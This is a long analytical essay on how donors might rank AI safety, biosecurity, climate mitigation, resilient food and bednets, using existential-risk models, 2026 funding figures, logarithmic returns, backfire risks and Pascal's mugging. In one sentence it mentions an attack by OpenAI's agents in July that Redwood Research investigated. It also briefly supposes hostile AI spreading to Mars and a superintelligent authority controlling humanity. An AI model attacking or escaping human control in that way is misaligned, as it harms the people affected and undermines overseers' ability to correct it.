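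In 2020, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued on economic grounds that as people get richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a sensible society moves more of its labour and research into safety. In his model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he points out that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while most pessimists worry about technology. Safety research can also create risks, since a system that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could deflect one towards it. Finally, the result assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, while pessimists complain that they spend far too little.

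Others expect settling other planets to keep humanity safe. It would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A hostile AI system or an engineered virus could spread to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would offer more protection, but establishing them would take millennia.

The argument that matters most to AI safety donors is that aligned AI would end the dangerous period. Bostrom has discussed one version, in which a single authority uses superintelligent AI to manage every other existential risk. Thorstad mentions this argument but sets it aside as too large for his paper. If AI can do this, the dangerous period could end within a century, and work on pandemics or nuclear war would also become more valuable because it helps humanity survive until then. But the system would have to stop anyone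 from building a dangerous technology for thousands of centuries. An authority with that much control could also cause a permanent catastrophe if bad rulers ran it.

The hypothesis can dominate the calculation even if a donor doubts it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% a century and a 10% chance that it falls to 0.01% after this one. Surviving this century is worth five centuries in the first case and about 10,000 in the second, so the average is roughly 1,000. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, makes a similar point, citing Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Thorstad's models are a good reason to distrust any estimate that assumes a long future, but they don't make the expected future short unless a donor is nearly certain that the risk will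 stay high.

### How long the protection lasts

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's study for Rethink Priorities, extends Thorstad's models to count in years instead of centuries and to vary how long a cut in risk lasts. A law that makes AI safer, for example, might survive for only one election cycle. The starting risk is about 20% a century. The table shows the value of reducing that risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years, measured in time lived by today's whole population.

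| How the risk develops | Value per year stays constant | Grows steadily | Grows with the cube of time | Grows fast, then levels off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 4 hours | 1 day | 4 months | 180 years |
| Declines gradually | 5 hours | 1 day | 7 months | 203 years |
| Time of perils | 3.2 days | 11 months | 54,600 years | 8,620 years |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 9 months | 44,100 years | 6,990 years |

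Cubic growth is a rough model of expansion through space. A second dangerous period lowers the value by only about a fifth. This partly answers Thorstad's worry about future technologies, provided the dangers remain few and brief.

Muñoz Morán counts a year of today's world as 8 billion people living at 85% of full health. The best global health charities provide a year of healthy life for roughly $100, and at that price four hours are worth about $340 million and 3.2 days about $6 billion. The cut in risk is about one microprobability, which Greaves and MacAskill estimate AI safety work could achieve for $100 million. AI safety would therefore do about 3 times as much good per dollar as global health under constant risk and 60 times as much in a time of perils, even without any growth.

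Extra years of protection add more at first than they do later. In the time of perils scenario with constant value, extending the protection from one year to 50 multiplies the benefit by 50, while extending it from 50 years to 2,000 multiplies it by only 3.5. Muñoz Morán doubts that many projects would last more than 50 years. Politics and technology change, and somebody else might have taken the same step a few years later anyway.

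### Tarsney's thresholds

Tarsney (2023), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, asks whether people can predictably affect the distant future. He compares two ways to spend $1 million. One is public health programmes in poor countries, which would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. The other is work to prevent an existential catastrophe, for which he counts only the benefits after the year 3022.

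His estimate of what that work achieves is deliberately low. He assumes that if everyone on Earth did nothing else for a thousand years, they would raise the chance of surviving that period by one percentage point. A million dollars buys a proportional share of that effort, which raises the chance by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

Later events can wipe out the difference a donor makes. Another catastrophe might destroy the civilisation the donor helped to save, or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have taken its place. If such events happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that the donor's effect still exists after t years is e^(−rt). Preventing the catastrophe beats the health programmes only if r is low enough.

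| Assumptions | Increase in survival chance per $1 million | Yearly rate must be below |
|---|---|---|
| People settle other stars | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000135 (1 in 7,400) |
| People stay on Earth | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.000000012 (1 in 83 million) |
| People stay in the Solar System, with 100 times as much value a year | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.006 (1 in 170) |

The middle threshold is very demanding, since the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed it. But the threshold depends on the tiny figure for what $1 million achieves. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI safety is 10⁻⁸, half a million times as high. If that improvement lasts until 3022, the threshold is 0.006 a year, even for people who stay on Earth and live no better than today. That rate means a 45% chance of such an event in every century. The epistemic challenge is therefore serious mainly for donors who think their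 money does much less than Greaves and MacAskill assume.

Tarsney also found that a little optimism reverses the result. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the yearly rate is no higher than one in a million. Preventing catastrophe then does at least 47 times as much good as the health programmes. He is uneasy about this conclusion because it relies on very small probabilities of enormous gains.

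### When a lost population never returns

Alexandrie and Eden argue that preventing extinction is not the only way to do lasting good. They find that, in standard population models, other interventions have persistent benefits large enough to make them at least as cost-effective.

In the simplest such model, each generation is a fixed multiple of the one before. If a disaster kills 1% of people, and the young die at the same rate as everyone else, every later generation is also 1% smaller. So 1% of all future lives are lost, the same expected loss as from a 1% chance of extinction.

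Saving one person out of 8.2 billion is then worth as much as lowering the chance of extinction by 1 in 8.2 billion, no matter how many people the future holds. Counting future generations multiplies both benefits equally, so the ranking is the same as when only present lives count. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, bednets would beat AI safety by three to one even with 10¹⁴ future lives at stake. Parfit's comparison also reverses, because the 99% war would destroy 99% of the future and killing the survivors would destroy only the last 1%.

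All of this assumes that the missing people are never replaced. If land and food limit the population, survivors have more of both, raise larger families, and bring the population back to its old level. In that case, only extinction causes a permanent loss of population. Thorstad notes that most economists think those limits no longer hold population down, which supports Alexandrie and Eden's view for the next few centuries. The fixed multiple is hard to believe over thousands of centuries, because steady growth would eventually fill any planet and steady decline would end in extinction. If humanity lasts that long, its population must at some point settle near a limit.

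### Discounting, possible people and bad futures

Economists usually discount future benefits by several per cent a year. At 1%, an endless future in which every year is as good as this one is worth about 100 years of today's world, and at 3% it is worth about 33. Discounting also lowers the value of climate mitigation, because at 3% a death from heat 70 years from now counts 13% as much as one today.

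Many philosophers see no good reason to care less about people just because they live later. Thorstad points out that a high extinction risk still lowers the expected value of future benefits, because a benefit has no value if nobody is there to enjoy it. An extinction risk of 20% a century works like a discount rate of 0.22% a year.

Some donors think a merely possible person loses nothing by never existing. On this view, the only lives lost in an extinction are those of people who exist now or will exist whatever happens. The strictest form of this view creates a problem for climate donors too. Parfit observed that large policies change who meets whom, and so which children are born. A woman who dies in a heatwave in 2095 might never have existed under a different energy policy, so it is hard to say that today's emissions made her worse off. A donor who wants to prevent her death therefore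 has to care about whoever comes to exist.

The future could also be bad. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a surviving humanity causes as much suffering as it would otherwise have produced happiness, perhaps by mistreating vast numbers of animals or digital minds. The expected value of survival is then 0.8 − 0.2, or 60% of the value of a good future. If the chance were 50%, survival would have no expected long-term value. In the 20% case, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.6% of the value of a good future, while raising the chance of a good future from 80% to 81% adds 2% if humanity survives. This gives donors who worry about bad futures a reason to prefer work on who controls AI and how people treat digital minds to work that only keeps people alive.

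### Collapse without recovery

The longtermist cases for climate and nuclear work depend on what happens after a disaster that leaves survivors. Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war and a 0.1% existential risk from it imply that civilisation would fail to recover from about 1 in 50 such wars. In the resilient foods model, the average loss from such a war was 42% of humanity's potential in the survey version and 7% in Sandberg's version. Marie Buhl's lowest estimate of the chance of a permanent catastrophe after such a war was 0.12%.

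Multiplying these figures by the same 5% gives an existential risk from nuclear war of between 0.006% and 2.1%. The low end is about a seventeenth of Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% for AI, and the high end is 21 times as large as their figure. Nobody has observed a global collapse, so a donor has little evidence for choosing between these estimates.

At $1 per tonne of emissions averted, climate mitigation matches Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for AI safety only if this century's emissions pose a 3.7% existential risk, which is 37 times Ord's figure. If warming had a 10% chance of causing a global collapse, the chance of that collapse being permanent would have to be more than one in three to produce a 3.7% risk.

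### How the causes rank

The table ranks the causes by cost per life saved under three measures, assuming that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI or from engineered pandemics. It uses a 1% risk for pandemics and lists AI twice, once with Greaves and MacAskill's risk estimate of 0.1% and once with the 3% that experts gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Losing the next three centuries counts as losing 30 billion lives. The food entry is CEARCH's policy campaign in the present-lives column and Buhl's food trials in the other two.

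The climate estimates use a cost of $1 per tonne of emissions averted and the 2.4 °C warming path. For the middle column, each tonne is assumed to keep causing deaths at its late-2090s yearly rate for another two centuries, which is generous because people may adapt. The estimate for the whole future uses a 0.01% existential risk from climate change.

| Rank | Present lives only | Next three centuries | Whole future (10¹⁴ lives) |
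|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Food, $167 | Food, $87 | Food, 3 cents |
| 2 | AI safety at 3% risk, $410 | AI safety at 3% risk, $110 | AI safety at 3% risk, 3 cents |
| 3 | Biosecurity, $1,200 | Biosecurity, $330 | Biosecurity, 10 cents |
| 4 | Bednets, $4,000 | Climate, $1,200 | AI safety at 0.1% risk, $1 |
| 5 | Climate, over $9,300 | AI safety at 0.1% risk, $3,300 | Climate, $370 |
| 6 | AI safety at 0.1% risk, $12,200 | Bednets, $4,000 | Bednets, $4,000 |

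The size of the future cancels out when a donor compares two ways of preventing extinction, so AI safety at 3% stays ahead of biosecurity in every column. The size of the future does matter when a donor compares either one with work that mostly saves lives in the near term, such as bednets.

Climate mitigation does best against AI safety in the middle column, because three centuries are long enough to include most victims of climate change but too short for extinction to outweigh everything else. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* reports similarly that, in a model limited to the next few generations, work on existential risk is probably no more than ten times as cost-effective as global health. In the table, AI safety does 36 times as much good as bednets over three centuries at the higher risk and 1.2 times as much at the lower.

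Bednets stay at $4,000 in all three columns because the table leaves out the descendants of the people they save. If each generation is a fixed multiple of the last, those descendants should be counted, and bednets would outrank AI safety at 0.1% risk in every column.

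## How much a further dollar changes

Most of the comparisons so far assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI, however much other donors already give. Funding has grown at least thirtyfold since Greaves and MacAskill made that assumption, so a donor in late 2026 has to estimate what a further dollar adds to a much larger field.

### What each cause already receives

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave $11.7–18.4 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, about 2.1% of all philanthropy. *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026), by two ClimateWorks staff members, gives a figure of $6 billion for the same year, apparently because it counts only foundations. Neither figure includes investment in clean energy, which was $2.2 trillion worldwide in 2025.

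For AI safety and biosecurity, the firmest recent figures are Coefficient Giving's own commitments, so they are minimums.

| Cause | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate mitigation | $11.7–18.4 billion | 2024 | Foundations and individuals worldwide |
| AI safety | $351 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving only |
| AI safety | Over $1 billion expected | 2026 | Coefficient Giving only |
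| Biosecurity | $65 million | 2025 | Coefficient Giving only |
| Biosecurity | Over $150 million | First eight months of 2026 | Coefficient Giving only |
| Engineered pandemics | $1–2 billion | One year | 80,000 Hours' broader estimate |

Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, gives a similar total for AI safety. He thinks 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in the field and direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which he expects to exceed $1 billion soon.

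Grant totals leave out the safety research that AI companies fund themselves. Impact List, a ranking of donors, gives safety work inside companies a weight of 0.3, according to a comment under *Introducing Impact List*. If companies spent a hypothetical $3 billion a year on it, counting it at that weight would add $900 million and nearly double the total.

The effect of a further dollar is harder to estimate for nuclear risk, because governments presumably provide most of the billions of dollars spent each year on preventing nuclear war. Charities have much less to spend, and they have lost a major funder.

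Which cause looks more neglected can depend on whose spending a donor counts. Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3.3%. Dividing each estimate by what Coefficient Giving is spending on that cause in 2026 gives biosecurity about one and a half times as much risk per dollar as AI. Using 80,000 Hours' figure of $1–2 billion for pandemic spending instead gives AI three to six times as much risk per dollar as pandemics. The second comparison is less fair because it sets a broad count of pandemic spending against a single funder's AI grants.

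### The logarithmic model

Suppose that each doubling of a field's funding F cuts the risk p by a fraction k. One more dollar is 1 ÷ (F × ln 2) of a doubling, where ln 2 is about 0.69, so

risk removed by an extra dollar = p × k ÷ (F × ln 2)

If the risk is 10% and each doubling of funding cuts it by 7%, an extra $1 million reduces the risk by about 20 microprobabilities when the field has $500 million, and by about 2 when it has $5 billion. The table shows the reduction in microprobabilities per extra $1 million, and adds two less optimistic sets of inputs, including the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI.

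| Funding of the field | 10% risk, 7% cut per doubling | 10% risk, 1% cut | 0.38% risk, 1% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 20 | 2.9 | 0.11 |
| $1.5 billion | 6.7 | 0.96 | 0.037 |
| $5 billion | 2.0 | 0.29 | 0.011 |
| $12 billion | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.0046 |

To save as many people alive today as bednets do, a $1 million donation has to reduce risk by about 0.03 microprobabilities. AI safety stays ahead of bednets until the field has about $330 billion using the inputs in the first column, or $1.8 billion using those in the last.

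The 7% has very weak support. It lies near the middle of a range that a reader mentioned in a comment on the online post *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*. The post had divided the field's total effect by the number of researchers, which gives an average. The reader objected that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the second 500 add less than the first. The reader suggested spreading the chance of success over successive doublings of effort, and wrote that the results would be similar but a bit smaller if a doubling cut risk by 5–10%, a range for which the comment gives no data.

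Another reader doubted that returns follow such a smooth curve. A brilliant researcher might fail to solve the problem alone but succeed with the right organisation around them, in which case later hires could be worth more than early ones. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* pointed out that AI safety may have no easy early discoveries, because researchers haven't yet agreed on basic methods. The commenter still thought logarithmic returns were the best guess, perhaps with some increasing returns within the first $100 million.

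The result also depends on what F includes. The reader who proposed the 5–10% meant all the effort the field has ever made, adjusted for quality. A donor should probably add what the field will spend later, because research accumulates and later money would fund some of the same progress anyway. Coefficient Giving alone will have committed more than $1.5 billion between 2024 and 2026. If the total reaches $12 billion before dangerous systems arrive, an extra $1 million removes 0.84 microprobabilities even with the hopeful inputs, whether the donor gives it early or late.

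### Published estimates for AI safety

*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ten ways to judge what these interventions achieve. It rates randomised trials as impossible and natural experiments as unlikely. It recommends estimating intermediate outputs, the results that come before any change in the risk itself, and checking the estimates against simple thresholds. It rates direct estimates of the reduction in risk as only a "maybe", though several people have made them.

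Impact List's figure for 2026 is $1.2 million per microprobability. According to *Introducing Impact List*, the site's creator got most of its numbers by asking language models made by Anthropic and OpenAI to synthesise existing research, and reviewed some of the results by hand. The site does not separate average from marginal effects or allow for the possibility that one donor's gift leads another to give less.

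Denkenberger's median of $2.5 million is close to this figure, but that is weak confirmation because the language models relied heavily on earlier research by effective altruists and may have used some of the same inputs.

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* gives a much more hopeful estimate, that a median safety researcher removes 31 microprobabilities. If a career costs $6 million, as in Denkenberger's model, that is about $190,000 per microprobability. At the other end, Greaves and MacAskill's assumption implies $100 million. A reader of *Prioritizing x-risks* discusses an intermediate figure for existential risk in general, $100 billion per percentage point, or $10 million per microprobability.

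Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities used a funding bar of $500 million per basis point when she assessed food trials. That is the most a funder should be willing to pay, not an estimate of what AI safety work achieves.

| Figure | Cost per microprobability | Cost per life, people alive now | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | $190,000 | $24 | Estimate for a median researcher, with $6 million per career |
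| Impact List | $1.2 million | $150 | Language models' synthesis of earlier research |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | $2.5 million | $300 | Median of a simulation |
| Rethink Priorities | $5 million | $610 | Funding bar |
| *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* | $10 million | $1,200 | Figure in a reader's comment |
| Greaves and MacAskill | $100 million | $12,200 | Authors' assumption, with a 0.1% risk |

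The figures differ by a factor of about 500, but much of that gap comes from disagreement about how large the risk is, rather than how much money reduces it. Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk from AI. If that risk is 10% instead of 0.1%, their assumption gives $1 million per microprobability, slightly below Impact List's figure. The logarithmic model gives $1.2 million if the risk is 10%, each doubling of funding cuts it by 7%, and funding is $12 billion. A donor who accepts the 10% can therefore reach about $1 million by several methods, though each includes a guess about what the money achieves. The simulated Climate Fund needed $16 million per microprobability.

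### A model that allows for failure and harm

Most of these estimates give a single average effect. In 2023 Rethink Priorities released a model that also keeps track of how often a project does nothing or makes matters worse. It covers global health, animal welfare and existential risk, and works as follows:

1. The user enters a range of values for each input, such as the yearly risk of extinction.
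2. The model draws 150,000 sets of values from those ranges.
3. In each run, it decides at random whether the project works, fails or backfires, and whether a catastrophe happens.
4. It counts the years of human life that the project gained or lost.

By default, the model counts only the next thousand years, with people staying on Earth. In the model, a project affects the risk for a few decades at most, so its main value lies in getting humanity through that period.

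The default settings for a very large AI project give it a 97.3% chance of no effect. If it has an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit would have been. Suppose the project lowers the risk by 1,000 microprobabilities when it works. Its expected effect is then

2.7% × (70% × 1,000 − 30% × 300) = 16.5 microprobabilities

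Without any chance of harm, the expected effect would be 18.9. The possible harm reduces the project's value by only an eighth, but this depends on the assumption that failures are milder than successes. If the harm were as large as the benefit, the expected effect would fall to 10.8. If it were more than 2.3 times as large, the project would raise the risk on balance. These settings are placeholders that users can change, and nobody has a record of past projects from which to estimate them.

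When Rethink Priorities allowed for a long future, the estimated value of reducing existential risk swung between positive and negative from one set of 150,000 simulation runs to the next. A project that lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000 changes the outcome in only one or two of those runs on average, but each can involve an enormous number of future lives. A single run in which the project backfires can therefore outweigh all the others. The average stabilizes only after billions of runs.

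Rethink Priorities also warns that the model draws each input independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, their expected value could be hugely negative. Nobody has shown that such a link exists. The organisation also says the model is inadequate for definitive comparisons between causes.

### When safety work raises the risk

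The possibility that safety work backfires is easier to judge with particular mechanisms in mind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped to develop, also helped turn language models into popular products. One commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* listed further dangers:

- A busy research field may give governments and companies a false sense of safety.
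- Safety researchers may draw more people into building powerful AI and so add to the race.
- Researchers who want credit for their ideas may publish dangerous ones.
- Fixing small failures may remove the warnings that would have made society more careful.

The same comment quotes Alexander Berger on Michael Nielsen's claim that effective altruists' worries about AI helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say Nielsen was right, but he thought the movement had not grappled enough with the possibility. A participant in the *Prioritizing x-risks* discussion was unsure whether anything besides building up the field had done more good than harm.

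The post replies that the long-term effects of most actions are unpredictable, but preventing extinction is unusually clear-cut. Any harms would have to be very large to outweigh a real chance of preventing it. This reply addresses doubts about whether survival is good, but leaves open whether the research makes survival more likely.

Even a small acceleration of AI development could cancel a gift's benefit, as an invented example shows. Suppose each extra year before advanced AI arrives lowers the risk by one percentage point, because people have longer to prepare. Bringing AI forward by one day then raises the risk by about 27 microprobabilities. A $1 million gift to a field with $500 million lowers the risk by only 20, so a one-day speed-up more than cancels the benefit. In a field with $5 billion, the same gift lowers the risk by 2, and a speed-up of less than two hours cancels the benefit.

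Most grants probably have a much smaller effect on the pace of AI. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, as Canelakes reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026). If that money brought advanced AI forward by a year, each $1 million would account for about six and a half minutes. A safety grant in the $5 billion field would have to speed up AI about 16 times as much per dollar as ordinary investment to cancel its own benefit. A few could, since a good training method may cost little to invent and every company can copy it.

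Uncertainty about whether a grant will reduce or increase risk is therefore a stronger reason to be selective about projects than to avoid the whole cause. A safety method that makes AI products more useful deserves more suspicion than a test for dangerous behaviour. The possibility of harm also matters more as funding grows, because each further grant directly removes less risk, while its side effects may not shrink.

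### The money from AI companies

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes describes three ways some of that value may reach charities. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) adds the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI.

| Source | Value | What could delay or reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, 5% of its shares | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | The company has announced no timetable |
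| Employees' pledges plus Anthropic's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until spring 2027 |
| Co-founders' pledges of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 a share | The founders can revoke them, and face restrictions for up to a year |
| The OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | $130 billion | A stake is not a spending commitment |

The foundation's stake in OpenAI is valued at $130 billion, which implies that the company is worth $500 billion. That is a third of Anthropic's value at its listing and is probably too low. If the foundation spent 5% of the $130 billion each year, it would have $6.5 billion a year to give.

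Three people have estimated how much such holdings could add to yearly giving. Berger expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list their shares, as Stan reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). By his comparison, that is four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* cites at least $37 billion, from what it calls "napkin math" by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Forbes Croatia's *AI boom je stvorio novu generaciju mladih filantropa* gives about $30 billion, from the head of philanthropy at JPMorgan's private bank. All three projections depend on future share prices and on whether rich people keep their promises to give.

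None of them estimates how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic has mentioned work on AI's effects on jobs as one possible use of its fund, and says that much of its safety research will continue inside the company. Other causes are also seeking the money. Lewis Bollard, who runs Coefficient Giving's farm animal programme, has raised $40 million in 2026, helped by informal dinners at AI companies. If AI safety received a hypothetical 5% of Berger's $40 billion, it would get another $2 billion a year, about twice what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

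### Funders with a stake in AI

Several of these funders own part of the companies whose risks they would pay to reduce. Anthropic's fund, founders and employees hold shares in the company, and the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Dustin Moskovitz, who founded Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. KSL reports that the couple moved that stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally.

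Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the value of AI companies. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. A $10 fall in Anthropic's share price would cut about $8.5 billion from its Public Benefit Fund alone. Such a fall could follow a serious accident or a strict new law, which is when independent researchers would have the most work to do.

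Shareholders also have a financial reason to avoid funding work that would lower the share price, such as a campaign to slow AI development. This does not show that the incentive has made any grant worse, and Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. But Anthropic says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. A donor with no AI shares may therefore do more good by supporting independent policy work than by funding more of the research that the companies already want.

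### Whether AI safety is still neglected

AI safety funding is still small compared with climate philanthropy. One percent of climate philanthropy is $117–184 million, while 1% of Coefficient Giving's expected AI commitments for 2026 is about $10 million. AI safety also receives a small fraction of the $100 billion a year that Jones thought easy to justify. But a field can have far less money than it ideally would and still have trouble using its next dollar well.

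The shortage in AI safety may be of people who can choose and run projects. If 30 to 60 grantmakers direct $1 billion a year, each is responsible for an average of $17–33 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money "might take years to deploy" because there are too few grantmakers. FAR.AI, a research organisation that received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to pass on as grants, says on its *Grantmaking* page that it considers only researchers nominated by experts because it lacks the capacity to evaluate more.

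Hiring more grantmakers would not be enough if there are few good projects to fund. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding. But he said that when his team looked for opportunities it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready for money. Since then, more organisations may have become ready to expand, but the budget has also grown several times over.

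Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* argues that total funding is still too low. It also says that Coefficient Giving can typically offer outside donors grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. This is plausible because Good Ventures is poorly placed to support some organisations and areas. In the logarithmic model, giving to these grants is equivalent to giving to a field with a fifth to half as much funding. However, Coefficient Giving is recruiting donors, and the claim rests on its own assessment of its grants.

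AI safety is therefore much less neglected than it was, but parts of it still lack money. A small donor who adds to a large funder's standard grants should expect much less than the average effect, especially if the funder would have filled the gap anyway. Paying for someone to find and assess new projects could be worth more, because it helps the field use later funding.

### Giving now or later

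Future funding is a reason to give early only if it would make later gifts less useful. Suppose a donor invests $1 million at 20% a year and has $1.73 million after three years, while the field's yearly funding quadruples. If the value of a gift depends on funding in the year it arrives, each dollar then does a quarter as much good, and waiting achieves 43% as much as giving now.

The result reverses if only the total spent before advanced AI arrives matters. A dollar then counts the same whether it is spent early or late, so the donor gains 73% by waiting. A 10% chance each year that AI arrives first would reduce the gain to 26%. On this view, the case for giving now depends on early work making later work more productive. Training researchers and setting up organisations can do this, and because both take time, gifts that fund them are the hardest to postpone.

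Waiting also gives donors time to learn which projects backfire, but they would learn little unless someone funds studies in the meantime. Donors who wait miss some opportunities, such as the chance to influence a law while legislators are drafting it.

Donors who expect the new wealth to cover today's needs should allow for long delays. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Many employees also put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants, and Canelakes notes that these have no yearly payout requirement.

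## The case for spreading donations instead of maximising expected value

A donor may estimate each catastrophe's probability, the size of the loss and the effect of a further dollar, yet still not give the whole budget to the cause with the highest expected value. Some donors distrust any calculation in which a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweighs everything else. Others think the highest estimate is probably wrong, or dislike gambles that usually achieve nothing. Economists have also shown that a society cannot always evaluate projects to avert catastrophes one at a time. Only some of these reasons support dividing the budget, because several merely change which cause ranks first.

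### Pascal's mugging

In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version of the story, a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a magical reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however low Pascal sets the odds, the mugger can promise a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

Dylan Matthews of Vox used the story to argue against donating to AI safety in 2015, after a conference of effective altruists at Google. *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021) reprints the passage. People had told him that even a minute chance of reducing AI risk was worth more than fighting poverty, because 10⁵² people might live in the future. Matthews replied that a wizard could use the same reasoning to demand $10 for a spell that prevents extinction. Even if the wizard had only a 1 in 10¹⁹ chance of being right, the spell would save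 more than 10³² lives in expectation. Evans (2015) made a similar criticism in *The Great AI Swindle*.

Matthews also complained that the probabilities were invented. Nobody could say whether donating $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, lowered the risk by 10⁻¹⁷ or by something like 10⁻⁶⁶, and the difference determined whether the gift was excellent or worthless. In *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), the blogger Scott Alexander replied that 10⁻⁶⁶ is too small to be a believable estimate of anything. He calculated the odds that a researcher wins the lottery twice and is also struck by a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb in one particular second, just as a presidential election ends in a tie. The result was 10⁻⁶⁵, ten times Matthews's lower figure. This is a fair objection to 10⁻⁶⁶, but it provides no evidence for 10⁻¹⁷.

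It is unclear how many people ever relied on such tiny chances. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* says that MIRI had rejected this reasoning years earlier, but Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most of the MIRI supporters he had met argued that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity.

Matthews (2026) has since written, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, that he was wrong to dismiss the people who expected AI to transform the world, and he now works for Coefficient Giving. His wizard example is still a problem for any case for AI safety that depends on 10⁵² future lives.

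### Why a small effect is different from a small risk

Most AI safety donors reply that the danger is not improbable, with common estimates ranging from about 0.1% to 10%. But a single gift reduces the risk very little. Impact List estimates that $1,000 lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 1.2 billion, while Greaves and MacAskill's figure is 1 in 100 billion.

Voting also offers a tiny chance of a large effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman and two colleagues estimated that an average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Few people think of voting as a Pascal's mugging, because voters together decide the result. Aviation regulators also act on chances of around one in a million.

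How well the comparison works depends on how much all the donors together reduce the risk. If $1 billion removes 1% of a 10% risk, they lower the risk by 1 in 1,000. If the risk is 0.1%, they lower it by 1 in 100,000, so the whole billion would almost certainly make no difference, though the odds are still far better than the wizard's. The reply fails for the reduction of 10⁻²⁰ in Bostrom's second calculation, because even a billion gifts that each reduced the risk by that much would lower it by only 1 in 100 billion.

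### The price of rejecting fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of an enormous gain always beats a certain large gain. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that it is hard to avoid. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

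Any theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of these properties:

- It is reckless: for any certain gain and any tiny probability, there is a finite prize large enough to make the gamble better.
- It is timid: at some point, no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning.
- It is non-transitive: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

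If a theory is not timid, the devil can always offer a ticket better than the last. If the theory is also transitive, the final ticket must be better than the first, which makes the theory reckless. Expected value is reckless if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. In the example, each swap multiplies the expected years of life by 10 × 0.999, or 9.99.

Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with both timid and reckless theories. Under timid theories, the best choice can depend on distant events that the choice doesn't affect. Under reckless theories, any chance of an infinite gain, however small, is better than any finite gain, so infinite possibilities could outweigh the ordinary reasons for a decision.

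Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless option. In his main example, a donor has $2,000, which could either save one life for certain through bednets or fund research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. He admits that choosing the research seems wrong, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than a safe one.

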